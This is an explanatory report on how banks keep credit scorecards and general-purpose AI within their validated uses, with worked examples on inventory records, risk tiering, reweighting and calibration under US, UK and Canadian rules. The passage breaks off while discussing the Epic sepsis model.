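# Keeping bank models and general-purpose AI within their validated uses

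## What a validated use is, and how models outgrow it

Banks run much of their business on models, which are quantitative methods that turn input data into estimates. Banks use these estimates to decide, for example, whether to lend to someone, what a bond is worth, or how large a loss to plan for in a recession. Before a bank relies on a model, reviewers who did not build it normally test whether it works for its intended use. The test gives little information about other uses, but banks reuse models anyway because a new one costs money and the old one is already running. Model risk management is the banking discipline that deals with this problem, among others. The same problem now arises with general-purpose AI, which employees can use for almost any task.

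### How the use of a credit scorecard spreads

A credit scorecard estimates which borrowers are likely to fail to repay. To build one, a bank takes a sample of past borrowers and sorts them into good and bad accounts by its own definition (bad might mean three months behind on payments). It then fits a statistical model that assigns points based on features such as income, years in the same job and past missed payments. The points add up to a score. Suppose a bank builds its scorecard from people who applied for personal loans at its branches. Loan officers see the scores and look most closely at the lowest-scoring applicants. Reviewers test the scorecard on branch applicants and find that low scorers default more often.

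The bank then starts offering credit cards online and uses the same scorecard for those applicants. Every applicant still gets a score, and it looks as trustworthy as before. But the point values came from branch customers borrowing fixed sums, and years in the same job may mean something different for a 22-year-old opening a card on a phone. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, told them that its examiners had found banks using scorecards for products, groups of applicants and regions the scorecards weren't developed for, without checking that they worked there (OCC, 1997).

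A bank can also start using a scorecard for a new decision about the same customers. To rank applicants, the scores only need to put them in the right order. If the bank later uses the scores to calculate how much capital to hold against possible losses, it needs accurate default rates. In workshop slides, the OCC (2006) warned that a model chosen for separating high from low risk may predict the likelihood of default poorly.

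The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a common measure of scorecard performance, helps explain why. At each score, an analyst compares the share of all defaulters who scored below it with the share of all other borrowers who did. The statistic is the largest gap between those shares. In the OCC's worked example of about a million accounts, 56.82% of the defaulters but only 30.36% of the rest scored below 40, a gap of about 26.5 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the predicted default rate. A scorecard that assigns default probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4% to three groups whose true rates are 2%, 4% and 8% therefore gets the same result as one with the right probabilities. A loan officer loses nothing by using it, but a bank that uses it to set capital will hold too little.

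Finally, the customers and the decision can stay the same while the bank relies more on the score. At first the loan officer reads the whole file and treats the score as one input. With more files and less time, the officer starts following the score in nearly every case, and eventually the bank removes the officer and automatically declines everyone below a cut-off. If the original test measured how well officers decided with the score in front of them, it is weak evidence of how well the score works alone, because the officers were catching some of its mistakes. This is probably the hardest kind of spread to notice, since officers can change their habits without anyone filing a request.

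Supervisors treat reliance as a risk in itself. For example, the OCC (2026) wrote in a framework for examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

### Validated use, approved use, scope creep and drift

Validation is an independent review of whether a model performs as expected for a stated use and where its limits lie. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) ties it to the model's "design objectives and business uses", so a model can be valid only for particular uses. A use is validated when someone has gathered evidence about it and reviewers have examined that evidence. Each validated use covers a population, a decision and a degree of reliance, which are the three respects in which the scorecard's use spread.

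An approved use is one that the bank or its supervisor has permitted. Approved and validated uses should be the same, but they can differ. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete, under suitable controls. In its *Model risk management principles for banks*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, treats using a model without approval, without validation or outside its intended purpose as separate exceptions, and says a bank should report any of them promptly to senior management.

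Scope creep is the spread of a model into uses that nobody validated or approved. In an extension of use, by contrast, someone proposes applying the model to a new population, product or decision, and the bank reviews the proposal. Applying the model to the online credit cards could have been either one, depending on whether anyone proposed it for review.

Model drift is a loss of accuracy caused by changes in the world while the model's use stays the same. If a recession doubles defaults among the same sort of branch applicants, the scorecard has drifted. The distinction is less clear when a bank begins taking branch-loan applications through brokers. The mix of applicants may change while the product name stays the same, and staff may well record the result as drift. Scope creep is the better description, because the bank's own decision changed the population.

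Distinguishing drift from scope creep matters because they need different fixes. A bank can often correct drift by re-estimating the model on recent data from the same use. With scope creep, it first has to ask whether the model is suitable for the new use at all. Drift is also easier to find, because a bank that already compares predicted with actual defaults will eventually see the gap widen, but it may have no such comparison for a use that nobody recorded.

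### Wrong models and misused models

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7, gives two main reasons why models cause harm. A model may contain fundamental errors, for instance in its data, assumptions or code, or the bank may use a sound model wrongly.

The OCC's 2006 slides describe a simulation of 10,000 borrowers whose defaults depended on six known factors. The OCC fitted several scorecards to the simulated data, including one that left out a real factor and included a variable with no true effect. This scorecard reached a Kolmogorov-Smirnov value of 82.0 on the data used to build it, which looks excellent. Testing on a fresh validation sample exposed the error. The value fell to 57.6, while a correctly specified scorecard's value fell only from 94.9 to 93.6.

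The same test does not expose misuse. Fresh data from branch borrowers will confirm that the branch scorecard works on branch borrowers, even if the bank also uses it to score many online card applicants. A misused model can therefore have a clean validation report, which may even encourage the misuse by improving the model's reputation.

Under SR 11-7, a bank can use a model outside the environment it was designed for either intentionally, by applying it to new products or markets, or inadvertently, as market conditions or customer behaviour change. The inadvertent case is largely what this section has called drift. On intentional use, the regulators noted that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. A lending team that approves more loans because it borrowed another team's scorecard has little reason to ask whether the scores are still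 accurate. When the US agencies rewrote the guidance in 2026, they reorganised much of the account of model risk but kept the warning that a "fundamentally sound model" can be high-risk if misused.

### Capital requirements and risk-weighted assets

Some of the best evidence on misused models comes from the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. To calculate that total, the bank multiplies each loan or other asset by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier assets, and adds up the results. Under the international Basel standards, the basic minimum is 8% of the total, before additions. Risk weights come either from a standard table or, if the supervisor agrees, from a formula that uses estimates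 from the bank's own models.

If a bank's model gives a €200,000 home loan a 1% probability of default, and the bank would lose 20% of the balance after a default, the Basel formula for home loans gives a risk weight of about 25%. The loan then adds €50,000 of risk-weighted assets and requires roughly €4,000 of capital. At a 2% probability, the risk weight is about 39% and the capital roughly €6,250. So if the true probability is 2%, a scorecard that ranks borrowers perfectly but estimates default rates at half their true level would cut the capital for this loan by more than a third. A bank saves money when its models produce low risk estimates, which is a large part of why supervisors want a say in those models.

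### The rules and their legal force

Four sets of rules matter most here, and they differ a good deal in how far they bind.

In the United States, SR 11-7 was always supervisory guidance, which described what examiners would look for but did not have the force of a regulation. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, SR 26-2, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism, but a footnote in SR 26-2 preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or unsafe practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore still object to a misused scorecard, but has to base the objection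 on the danger it creates rather than on a departure from the guidance. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 scorecard bulletin and its examiners' handbook on model risk the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

European Union law is much stricter but applies more narrowly. A bank there may use its own models to calculate its capital requirements only if its supervisor has given permission in advance. For the largest euro-area banks, that supervisor is the European Central Bank. If the bank stops meeting the conditions and cannot fix the problem, the supervisor can revoke the permission or limit it to the areas that still comply. A scorecard that only ranks applicants for a marketing campaign does not need this permission.

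The United Kingdom has both layers. Banks need the PRA's permission to use internal models for capital, and for the banks that hold it, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out broader expectations in five principles. These have applied since 17 May 2024 and cover every model that informs the bank's business decisions, whether or not it relates to capital. They remain in force, with a change that took effect on 23 April 2026. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) states that meeting the SS1/23 expectations is not a condition of getting permission for a capital model, and that a bank receiving its first permission has 12 months to comply. The PRA called this a clarification of existing policy.

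Canada's regime is the newest and widest. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has published the final version of *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, whereas the 2017 version covered deposit-takers. Like SS1/23, it sets out expectations as principles. OSFI may go further on AI. Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*, reported that the superintendent, Peter Routledge, was considering a "safety code" with minimum standards for how banks use AI. As of October, there was no draft of the code.

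In general, the stricter rules cover fewer models. A scorecard used to rank applicants comes under the stricter rules if the bank starts using it to set capital. If the bank instead extends it from personal loans to credit cards, the scorecard may be subject only to the softer rules.

### Why general-purpose AI is harder

General-purpose AI is a model that can do many tasks and is not designed for any particular one. The main example is the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and responds to written instructions. Usually one company, the developer, builds and supplies the model, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own business. A bank is mostly a deployer.

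The builder of a scorecard knows the population, the decision and, at least at the start, how much weight the score will carry, but the developer of a language model knows none of these. The bank can supply them only for uses it has thought of, and the OCC's 2026 framework notes that banks keep deploying AI in ways that were "not previously contemplated". Starting a new use also takes far less effort with a language model. Moving a scorecard to another product usually means connecting it to new data, which gives someone a chance to question the move. An employee who has a language model for summarising loan files can ask it whether to approve the loan by typing one more sentence. This changes the decision the model is used for and, if the employee follows the answer, the degree of reliance, with no new software and perhaps no record that anyone will look at.

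Regulators disagree on whether a general-purpose AI assistant counts as a model. The US definition covers methods that produce "quantitative estimates". A written summary of a loan file is not one, and the US agencies have also left generative AI out of SR 26-2. The UK's PRA includes qualitative outputs in its definition, and Canada's OSFI explicitly includes AI methods. For a bank operating in all three countries, the same assistant could fall under model rules in London and, from May 2027, in Toronto, but not under the model guidance in New York.

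## Recording the approved use

A bank can recognise misuse of a model only if it has written down what the model is for. Without that record, staff can only argue about what the developers intended. If the bank that extended its branch-loan scorecard to online credit cards had recorded that the scorecard "ranks branch applicants for personal loans", anyone comparing that description with the card applications would have seen the mismatch.

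Banks should start recording a model's approved use before they build the model. In both 2011 and 2026, the US agencies advised banks to start development with a clear statement of purpose. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve explained that the purpose guides the choice of data, methods and tests. OSFI wants the statement to cover the model's scope and how people will use its results.

Besides the purpose, a usable record names the population and products the model covers, the decision it serves, the people who may use it, its known limits and its prohibited uses. The PRA expects banks to document the users of every model and makes those users accountable for staying within its purpose. It is therefore a warning sign if an unlisted team is using the scores. Known limits include what the PRA calls operating boundaries, the range of data the developers used to estimate the model. If nobody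 in the sample earned more than £150,000, a score for someone earning £400,000 is an extrapolation.

A list of prohibited uses is worth writing, even though unapproved uses are already off limits, because reviewers can often guess which of them will tempt people. For example, if reviewers tested only how well a scorecard ranks applicants, they can explicitly prohibit treating its scores as default rates.

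### What regulators expect in a model inventory

Banks keep these records in a model inventory, a register of their models. The four sets of rules differ on what it should contain.

| Rules | Models covered | Information about use |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011 to April 2026) | In use, under development or recently retired | Purpose, products, "actual or expected usage", restrictions |
| SR 26-2 (US, since April 2026) | In use or under development | No list of items; enough information to understand the risks |
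| SS1/23 (UK) | In use, under development or decommissioned | Intended use compared with actual use, operating boundaries, limitations |
| E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Every identified model, with a fuller entry if its risk is more than negligible | A description of use for all; approved uses and limitations in the fuller entry |

The PRA's version is the most useful for catching a breach, because it puts the intended and actual uses side by side. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked in 2011 for actual *or* expected usage, which let a bank record its planned use and never update the entry. The FDIC's October 2025 list of possible inventory items for its examiners included intended use and restrictions but not actual use. OSFI's "approved uses" tie the entry to a permission, and OSFI also expects banks to update the inventory promptly when a model's use changes.

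SR 26-2 has one short paragraph on the subject. The agencies describe a comprehensive inventory as "common industry practice" and leave its contents to the bank.

None of the four regimes lists the degree of reliance on a model as a separate inventory item. OSFI comes closest, by counting a model's level of autonomy among the factors in its risk rating. The omission matters because reliance can grow without anyone noticing.

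### An entry for a credit card scorecard

The invented entry below is for a UK bank's scorecard that ranks applicants for prime credit cards, which are for people with good repayment records. It combines the PRA's and OSFI's items and adds a line for reliance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | CC-014, Prime Card Application Scorecard, version 2.1; built in-house; in use since April 2026 |
| Purpose | Rank applicants by how likely they are to fall three months behind on payments within 18 months |
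| Population | UK residents with at least two years of credit history and no default in the past six years, applying through the bank's website, app or branches |
| Products | The bank's own prime cards, with credit limits up to £12,000 |
| Decision | Whether to accept or decline the application |
| Degree of reliance | An underwriter reads the whole file for the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and makes the decision; a low score alone is not a ground for declining |
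| Permitted users | Card underwriting team |
| Prohibited uses | Automatic declines; setting interest rates or credit limits; capital calculations and loss forecasts; loans, overdrafts and business cards |
| Operating boundaries | Incomes of £18,000 to £150,000 |
| Known limitations | Reviewers tested the ranking but not default rates; the sample (applications from 2022 and 2023) includes only people the bank accepted, and unemployment did not rise sharply in the period |
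| Inputs | Application form; credit bureau file; estimated monthly spending from model AF-007 |
| Outputs | Score from 0 to 1,000 on the underwriting screen; no feeds to other models |
| Risk tier | Medium: £310 million of card balances, direct effect on customers, low complexity |
| Owner and developer | Head of Card Lending; Retail Analytics |
| Reviewer and approver | Independent Validation; Model Risk Committee |
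| Last validation | February 2026; one open finding, on applicants who recently moved to the UK, due January 2027 |
| Actual use, September 2026 | 5,900 applications, all for approved products; underwriters declined 93% of the lowest-scoring fifth, against 71% in April |
| Exceptions | None |
| Next review | February 2027 |

The entry shows that scoring personal-loan applicants would fall outside the approved products and that capital calculations are on the prohibited list. Its figures for actual use also show that underwriters now decline nearly everyone at the bottom of the ranking. The applicants may be weaker than before, or the underwriters may have stopped reading the files. The figures don't establish which, so the model's owner has a reason to investigate.

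### Statements that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose the scorecard's stated purpose had been "supports credit decisions". That would cover ranking card applicants, setting mortgage rates and automatically declining small businesses. A reviewer could not use the statement to object to any plausible use of the scorecard in lending.

A bank can also record the approved use too narrowly, for example as "ranks applicants for the Platinum card at 19.9% interest, through version 4.2 of the website, for the Leeds underwriting team". Under that wording, a quarter-point rate change, a website update or an office move would each be a breach, and staff would have to request an exception every time. They would probably soon stop asking, or the approvers would stop reading the requests, and a serious change could go unnoticed among the trivial ones.

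It makes sense to record a detail if changing it would make the validation evidence less informative. Accepting applications through a price-comparison site might do that, because it could attract people who differ from those in the sample, but moving the underwriters to another office normally wouldn't. Some details, such as the income limits in the example, work best as ranges. Under the 2011 US guidance, if a variation of a model warrants its own validation, the bank should list it as a separate entry and cross-reference the two.

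### Risk tiering

A large bank has too many models to examine all of them equally closely, so it sorts them into tiers. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank might measure it by portfolio size. Purpose is the kind of decision the model is used for, and models for meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk generally rank as riskier. Weaknesses in the model, such as poor data or shaky assumptions, count separately as inherent risk.

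The PRA's model tiers combine materiality with a complexity rating. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's response to comments on its draft principles, reports that seven respondents found the tiering proposals too prescriptive. They worried that so many factors would make the results hard to understand, and the PRA gave banks more freedom to choose the complexity factors. Under OSFI's guideline, a model's rating determines how often and how deeply reviewers examine it, and how senior its approver must be.

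Exposure and purpose both depend on how a model is used, so its tier can become wrong even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate default rates for a £5 million trial of bicycle loans, and rates it immaterial. If the model understates the default rate by one percentage point and the bank loses 60% of the balance on each default, the unexpected loss is £30,000. Two years later, the managers of a £400 million car-loan portfolio adopt the same model. The same error would now cost £2.4 million. Because the code hasn't changed, the change log is empty and the register still lists the model as immaterial.

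The US agencies accept that managing the risk of an immaterial model may involve only identifying it and monitoring its performance and the conditions that could make it material. OSFI expects a new rating when a model's use changes materially. Both approaches depend on someone noticing the new use. The PRA expects reviewers to recheck a model's tier at each revalidation, but it also lets the tier determine how often the model is revalidated. A model wrongly placed in the bottom tier may therefore go longest without the check that would correct its tier.

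SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no interval, but *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026), a blog post from the modelling software maker MathWorks, points out that a bank's own policy or the capital rules may still impose one.

### Tools, vendor products and linked models

Even an accurate inventory can miss important uses, because it covers only what the bank counts as a model. In its 2021 examiners' handbook, since withdrawn, the OCC distinguished models from "tools" that apply fixed rules. It let each bank decide how to classify its systems and accepted that controls on tools could be "significantly less robust". A team that wanted to avoid validation therefore had a reason to call its model a tool.

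The PRA tries to close part of this gap by expecting banks to consider applying model controls to complex rule-based methods that matter to business decisions. It gives electronic trading and anti-money-laundering systems as examples. Several respondents objected that this expectation could extend model controls to methods that banks don't usually classify as models.

The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that user-built applications, including spreadsheets, were "particularly prone to model risk". For example, an analyst might copy the card scores into a spreadsheet that gives a higher credit limit to anyone above 700. The spreadsheet only compares two numbers, so it is hard to call it a model, but the scorecard's entry prohibits this use.

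When a bank buys a vendor product, it may record the purchase but not each use. Suppose it buys a fraud-detection package for card payments, and the lending team later starts screening loan applicants with one of the package's scores. The entry "fraud-detection package" would still be accurate, but it wouldn't show the new use. The bank needs to describe each use itself, since the vendor's description is written for many customers. It may have to do so without knowing much about how the product works. The PRA acknowledged that vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information, but it still expects a bank to obtain enough documentation to validate its own use.

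Use can also spread when one model feeds another. Say the loss-forecasting team starts using the card score as an input and records it as "application data". The scorecard's entry still shows no feeds to other models. Later, its developers change the scale from 0–1,000 to 300–850. The ranking stays the same, so the change is harmless for the approved use. But an applicant who used to score 200 now scores 410, and the loss forecast treats that person as much safer. The PRA expects a bank that adjusts a feeder model to warn the owners and users of related models, which it can do only if it has recorded the connection.

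### The narrower US definition

The 2011 definition of a model covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. In SR 26-2, the agencies added the word "complex" and dropped mathematical theories from the list. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

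There is a good case for narrowing the definition of a model. Domino, which sells software for managing models, argues that the old definition filled many banks' inventories with spreadsheets, rule engines and simple workflow tools, which made the inventories hard to maintain. Reviewers who spend their time on trivial tools have less time for a scorecard that affects hundreds of millions of pounds of lending. A bloated inventory is also more likely to be out of date.

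The exclusion depends on how a tool works, even though much of the risk comes from how it is used. Domino's *How to navigate SR 26-2* objects that a machine-learning model that approves credit is covered, while hand-coded rules making the same decision are not. That overstates the gap somewhat, because rules stay within the definition if they are based on statistical theory and the method is complex enough. A scorecard only adds up points, but its developers set those points using statistics. Still, the agencies don't define "complex", so a bank could argue that a short scorecard falls outside the definition.

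A bank is supposed to keep monitoring a model it rates immaterial, in case the model's use spreads. That guidance doesn't apply to a tool outside the definition of a model, although the agencies say the bank's broader risk management should determine suitable controls. If the bank deletes such tools from its inventory, it may have no record of their approved uses, and so no way to tell when a tool is used outside them.

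OSFI's two levels of record look like the better compromise. A bank can exempt a model with negligible risk from most controls, but it still tracks the exemption and keeps a short entry with the model's owner, rating and use. Narrowing the definition should save work mostly by preventing unnecessary validation, which a bank can also avoid by giving a model a low tier. The short entries also take work, since someone has to find the models and keep the descriptions current, and banks won't know how much until E-23 takes effect.

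## Testing whether the evidence carries over to a new use

When a bank's records show that a proposed use falls outside the approved one, reviewers have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Usually some of it does. A scorecard that has ranked credit card applicants well for years has probably captured something general about how people handle debt, which may also hold for car loans. But its success may depend partly on features of the card business that car lending doesn't share.

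### Validity belongs to a use

Specialists in educational testing have debated a similar problem for decades. A school might set an arithmetic exam to see which pupils have learned the year's material, and later use the marks to choose pupils for an advanced physics course. The questions and marks are the same, but the second use relies on the prediction that pupils with high marks will do well in physics, which nobody has checked. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that validation applies to a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, not to the test or the scores themselves.

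Kane recommends writing out the claims as an argument, including every inference and assumption between the test answers and the decision, and then judging whether the argument is complete and plausible. The argument for the card scorecard would be roughly that the application form records people's circumstances accurately, that the points rank riskier applicants below safer ones, that a given score goes with a known default rate, and that declining everyone below the cut-off leaves the bank better off. If the bank moves the scorecard to car loans and keeps the same form, the first claim may still hold, but the evidence for the other three comes from card borrowers.

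*Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) describes a rival view that treats validity as a property of the test itself. That view makes some sense for a thermometer, which measures temperature whatever people do with the reading. It fits a scorecard less well, because a scorecard predicts how particular people will behave under particular loan terms. The same problem arises with a language model's benchmark score.

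### What each part of validation assumes

In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC divided validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The 2026 guidance keeps all three. Each part depends on assumptions about how the bank will use the model.

To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine why the developers chose the model's data, variables and method. Those reasons often apply to only one use. Suppose a credit card scorecard deducts points from applicants who have used most of their existing card limits, because they may run up the new card too. That reason doesn't apply to a car loan, where the buyer borrows a fixed sum. The 2011 guidance called for reviewers to check that the development data were reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio or market, and described this as especially important for new products.

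A model's performance can depend closely on its original setting. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example, a neural network that researchers trained on hip X-rays to predict fractures. Its c-statistic, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with a fracture higher than one without, was 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched patients on factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from how hospitals handled suspected fractures, and another hospital may handle them differently.

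Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what actually happened, so reviewers cannot do it for a new use until that use has produced outcomes. In back-testing, the main method, they make the comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model, and they wait as long as the forecast covers. If a bank starts using a scorecard for car loans to predict whether borrowers will fall three months behind within 18 months, the first complete results arrive 18 months after the first loans. The agencies suggested early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a substitute for back-testing. For example, a bank could count missed first payments.

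Outcomes also reflect the judgement of any underwriters who overrule the score. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to analyse these overrides, and overrides that consistently improved the results were considered a sign of a weak model. A bank that plans to remove the underwriters should examine this record closely. The record will still be incomplete, because nobody knows whether the applicants the underwriters turned away would have repaid.

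Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Under the 2011 guidance, one purpose of monitoring was to verify that "any extension of the model beyond its original scope is valid". The Federal Reserve and the other agencies removed that from the monitoring section in 2026. They now describe "considering additional analysis" of the new use as sound practice, which is weaker because a bank can consider an analysis and decide not to do it. Monitoring helps only if the bank reports results for the new use separately.

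### When only the mix of borrowers changes

In the easiest case, the new use involves the same types of borrower in different proportions. The bank can then estimate the model's error in the new use by weighting its old cases to match the new proportions.

Let p(x) be the share of borrowers of type x in the old data, q(x) their share in the new use, and L(x) the model's average error for that type. The average error in the new use is the sum of q(x)L(x) over all types. This equals the sum of p(x)w(x)L(x), where

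w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

So the bank can take its old cases, multiply each one's error by w(x), and average the results.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 old cases, of which 5% are near-prime borrowers (people with a few blemishes on their credit records) and the rest are prime. In the new use, half the borrowers will be near-prime. Each borrower who passed the scorecard and then defaulted counts as an error.

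| | Prime | Near-prime |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases | 950 | 50 |
| Share of old cases, p(x) | 95% | 5% |
| Share in the new use, q(x) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, w(x) | 0.53 | 10 |
| Defaults among old cases | 38 (4%) | 6 (12%) |

The error rate in the old data is 4.4% (44 out of 1,000). The weighted rate is 8%, halfway between the rates for the two groups. A bank that applied the old rate to the new use would expect only slightly more than half the defaults that would occur.

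The weighted estimate is much less reliable than one from 1,000 cases, because half of it comes from 50 people. If three more of them had defaulted, it would have been 11%. Statisticians often describe the loss of information with an effective sample size:

(Σw)²/Σw².

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/5,263, or about 190. The weighted data are about as informative as 190 cases drawn from the new use. This is a rule of thumb, and it gives a somewhat high figure in this example because the outcomes of near-prime borrowers also vary more.

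The formula also helps a bank decide which data to collect. Another 1,000 prime cases would raise the effective sample size only from 190 to 195, while another 100 near-prime cases would raise it to about 518. If the old data contain no near-prime borrowers, p(x) is zero for them, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

Even 518 may be too few. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a prediction model on new data requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. The bank in the example has 44 defaults, only six of them among near-prime borrowers.

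### When the link between inputs and outcomes changes

Weighting assumes that each type of borrower will default as often in the new use as in the old one. This assumption can be wrong in several ways.

The 50 near-prime borrowers may be unusual. If the bank mostly lent to prime customers, its underwriters probably accepted these people as exceptions, perhaps because they had savings, which near-prime applicants in general may not have. If the bank recorded savings, it can include them in the borrower's type and reweight the cases, but otherwise it can't detect the difference from its data.

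The product may also change how people behave. Borrowers who need a car to get to work may pay the car loan before the card bill, while others may borrow more than they can afford because the dealer wants the sale. Suppose that near-prime borrowers in the new use will default either 12% of the time, as in the old data, or 25% of the time. The overall rate would be 8% in the first case and 14.5% in the second. None of the old cases came from the new use, so the old data fit both possibilities equally well, and more old data or better statistics wouldn't help tell which is right.

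Finally, the same input can mean different things in the old and new uses. Suppose the card business accepts the income that applicants state, while the car-loan business checks payslips. If card applicants tended to exaggerate, the points for a stated income of $50,000 reflect the risk of people who earned less. The scorecard will therefore rate car buyers with a verified $50,000 as riskier than they are. Van Calster and colleagues warn that more careful measurement can make a model's predictions worse in this way.

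A change in the mix of people a model is used on may explain only part of a drop in its performance. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues review, researchers tested 104 models of heart disease risk on new patients, and the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in the patients' characteristics raised it only to 0.68, so the mix explained about a third of the fall. The rest may have come from changed links between characteristics and outcomes, different measurements or models that fitted their original data too closely. Credit may be different, but a bank that relied on weighting alone would be making the optimistic assumption that only the mix had changed.

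The only direct evidence comes from outcomes in the new use. A bank can sometimes get these from a credit bureau or another lender, but it then has to check whether that lender's customers resemble its own. Otherwise it has to make some loans and wait for the outcomes. At a 5% default rate, it needs about 2,000 loans to observe 100 defaults, which is a large trial for a small bank. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to tell the model's users and senior management when the data were too thin for proper validation, and to add other controls. Whoever approves the extension should at least know which conclusions rest on data and which on judgement.

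### Ranking, calibration and the cut-off

If outcomes from the new use show that a bank's predictions were wrong, the bank still has to work out what kind of failure occurred. Suppose it uses its credit card scorecard for 10,000 car loans of $20,000 each, and loses 40% of the loan, or $8,000, on each default. The scorecard predicts that 2.5% of borrowers will default, which would mean 250 defaults and $2 million in losses. Instead, 5% default, and the bank loses $4 million.

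The bank could easily miss this in pooled figures. If it monitors the car loans together with 90,000 card accounts that default at the predicted rate of 3%, the combined default rate is 3.2% against a prediction of 2.95%, a gap so small that few people would investigate it.

The scorecard may still rank the car buyers well even if its predicted default rates are wrong. Suppose every borrower's odds of default (the chance of defaulting divided by the chance of not defaulting) are twice what the scorecard predicts. Then a predicted 1% is really about 2%, a predicted 2.5% about 5%, and a predicted 10% about 18%. The borrowers stay in the same order, but the scorecard is poorly calibrated, meaning its predicted rates don't match the actual ones. The bank can fix this by doubling the odds in every prediction.

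EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, failed in much the same way, except that its predictions were too high. Van Calster and colleagues report results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a check of ranking alone would have missed the problem. This was drift within an existing use, but Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration is also usually more fragile than ranking when a model moves to a new place.

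The 500 defaults on car loans could have a worse explanation. Suppose half the borrowers are salaried and half are self-employed, and the scorecard gives all of them a 2.5% chance of default. If 125 of the salaried borrowers and 375 of the self-employed default, the actual rates are 2.5% and 7.5%. Doubling everyone's odds would make the forecast of total losses about right, but it would predict about twice the actual risk for salaried borrowers and still understate the risk for the self-employed. The bank needs to add a variable or build a new model because the scorecard can't separate two groups with very different risks. Reviewers have to compare predicted and actual defaults by type of borrower, as well as by score, to tell this case from the simpler one.

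A bank with accurate default probabilities still has to choose a cut-off. If it gains G on a loan that the borrower repays and loses D on a default, it breaks even when the probability of default is G/(G + D). If a card account earns $300 or loses $2,700, the bank should accept applicants whose risk is below 10%. If a car loan earns $600 or loses $8,000, the limit is about 7%. A bank that kept its 10% limit for car loans would accept borrowers with a 9% risk and lose an average of about $174 on each.

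A bank that only wants to accept or decline applicants could move the cut-off instead of recalibrating the model. When the actual odds of default are twice the predicted odds, a true risk of 7% corresponds to a predicted risk of 3.6%. A cut-off of 3.6% would therefore select the right borrowers, but the bank would still underestimate its losses.

| What fails in the new use | What reviewers would see | Usual remedy |
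|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Defaulters no longer score clearly below other borrowers, or some groups are much riskier than others with the same score | A new model, or one re-estimated with data from the new use |
| Calibration | The order holds, but actual default rates are consistently above or below the predictions | Recalibration |
| Cut-off | The predictions are accurate, but the bank loses money on borrowers it only just accepts | A new cut-off, based on the new product's gains and losses |

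The 2026 US guidance mentions adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses to poor performance, but doesn't match them to particular failures. Recalibration is much cheaper than redevelopment, because a bank can estimate one correction to the odds from a modest number of defaults, whereas a new model needs enough data to estimate the effect of every variable. Managers therefore have a reason to call a ranking failure a calibration problem.

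### The Epic sepsis model

One of the best-documented cases of evidence failing to carry over comes from hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, developed a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an area under the curve (the same measure as the c-statistic) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that at an alert level of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds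 of those with sepsis.

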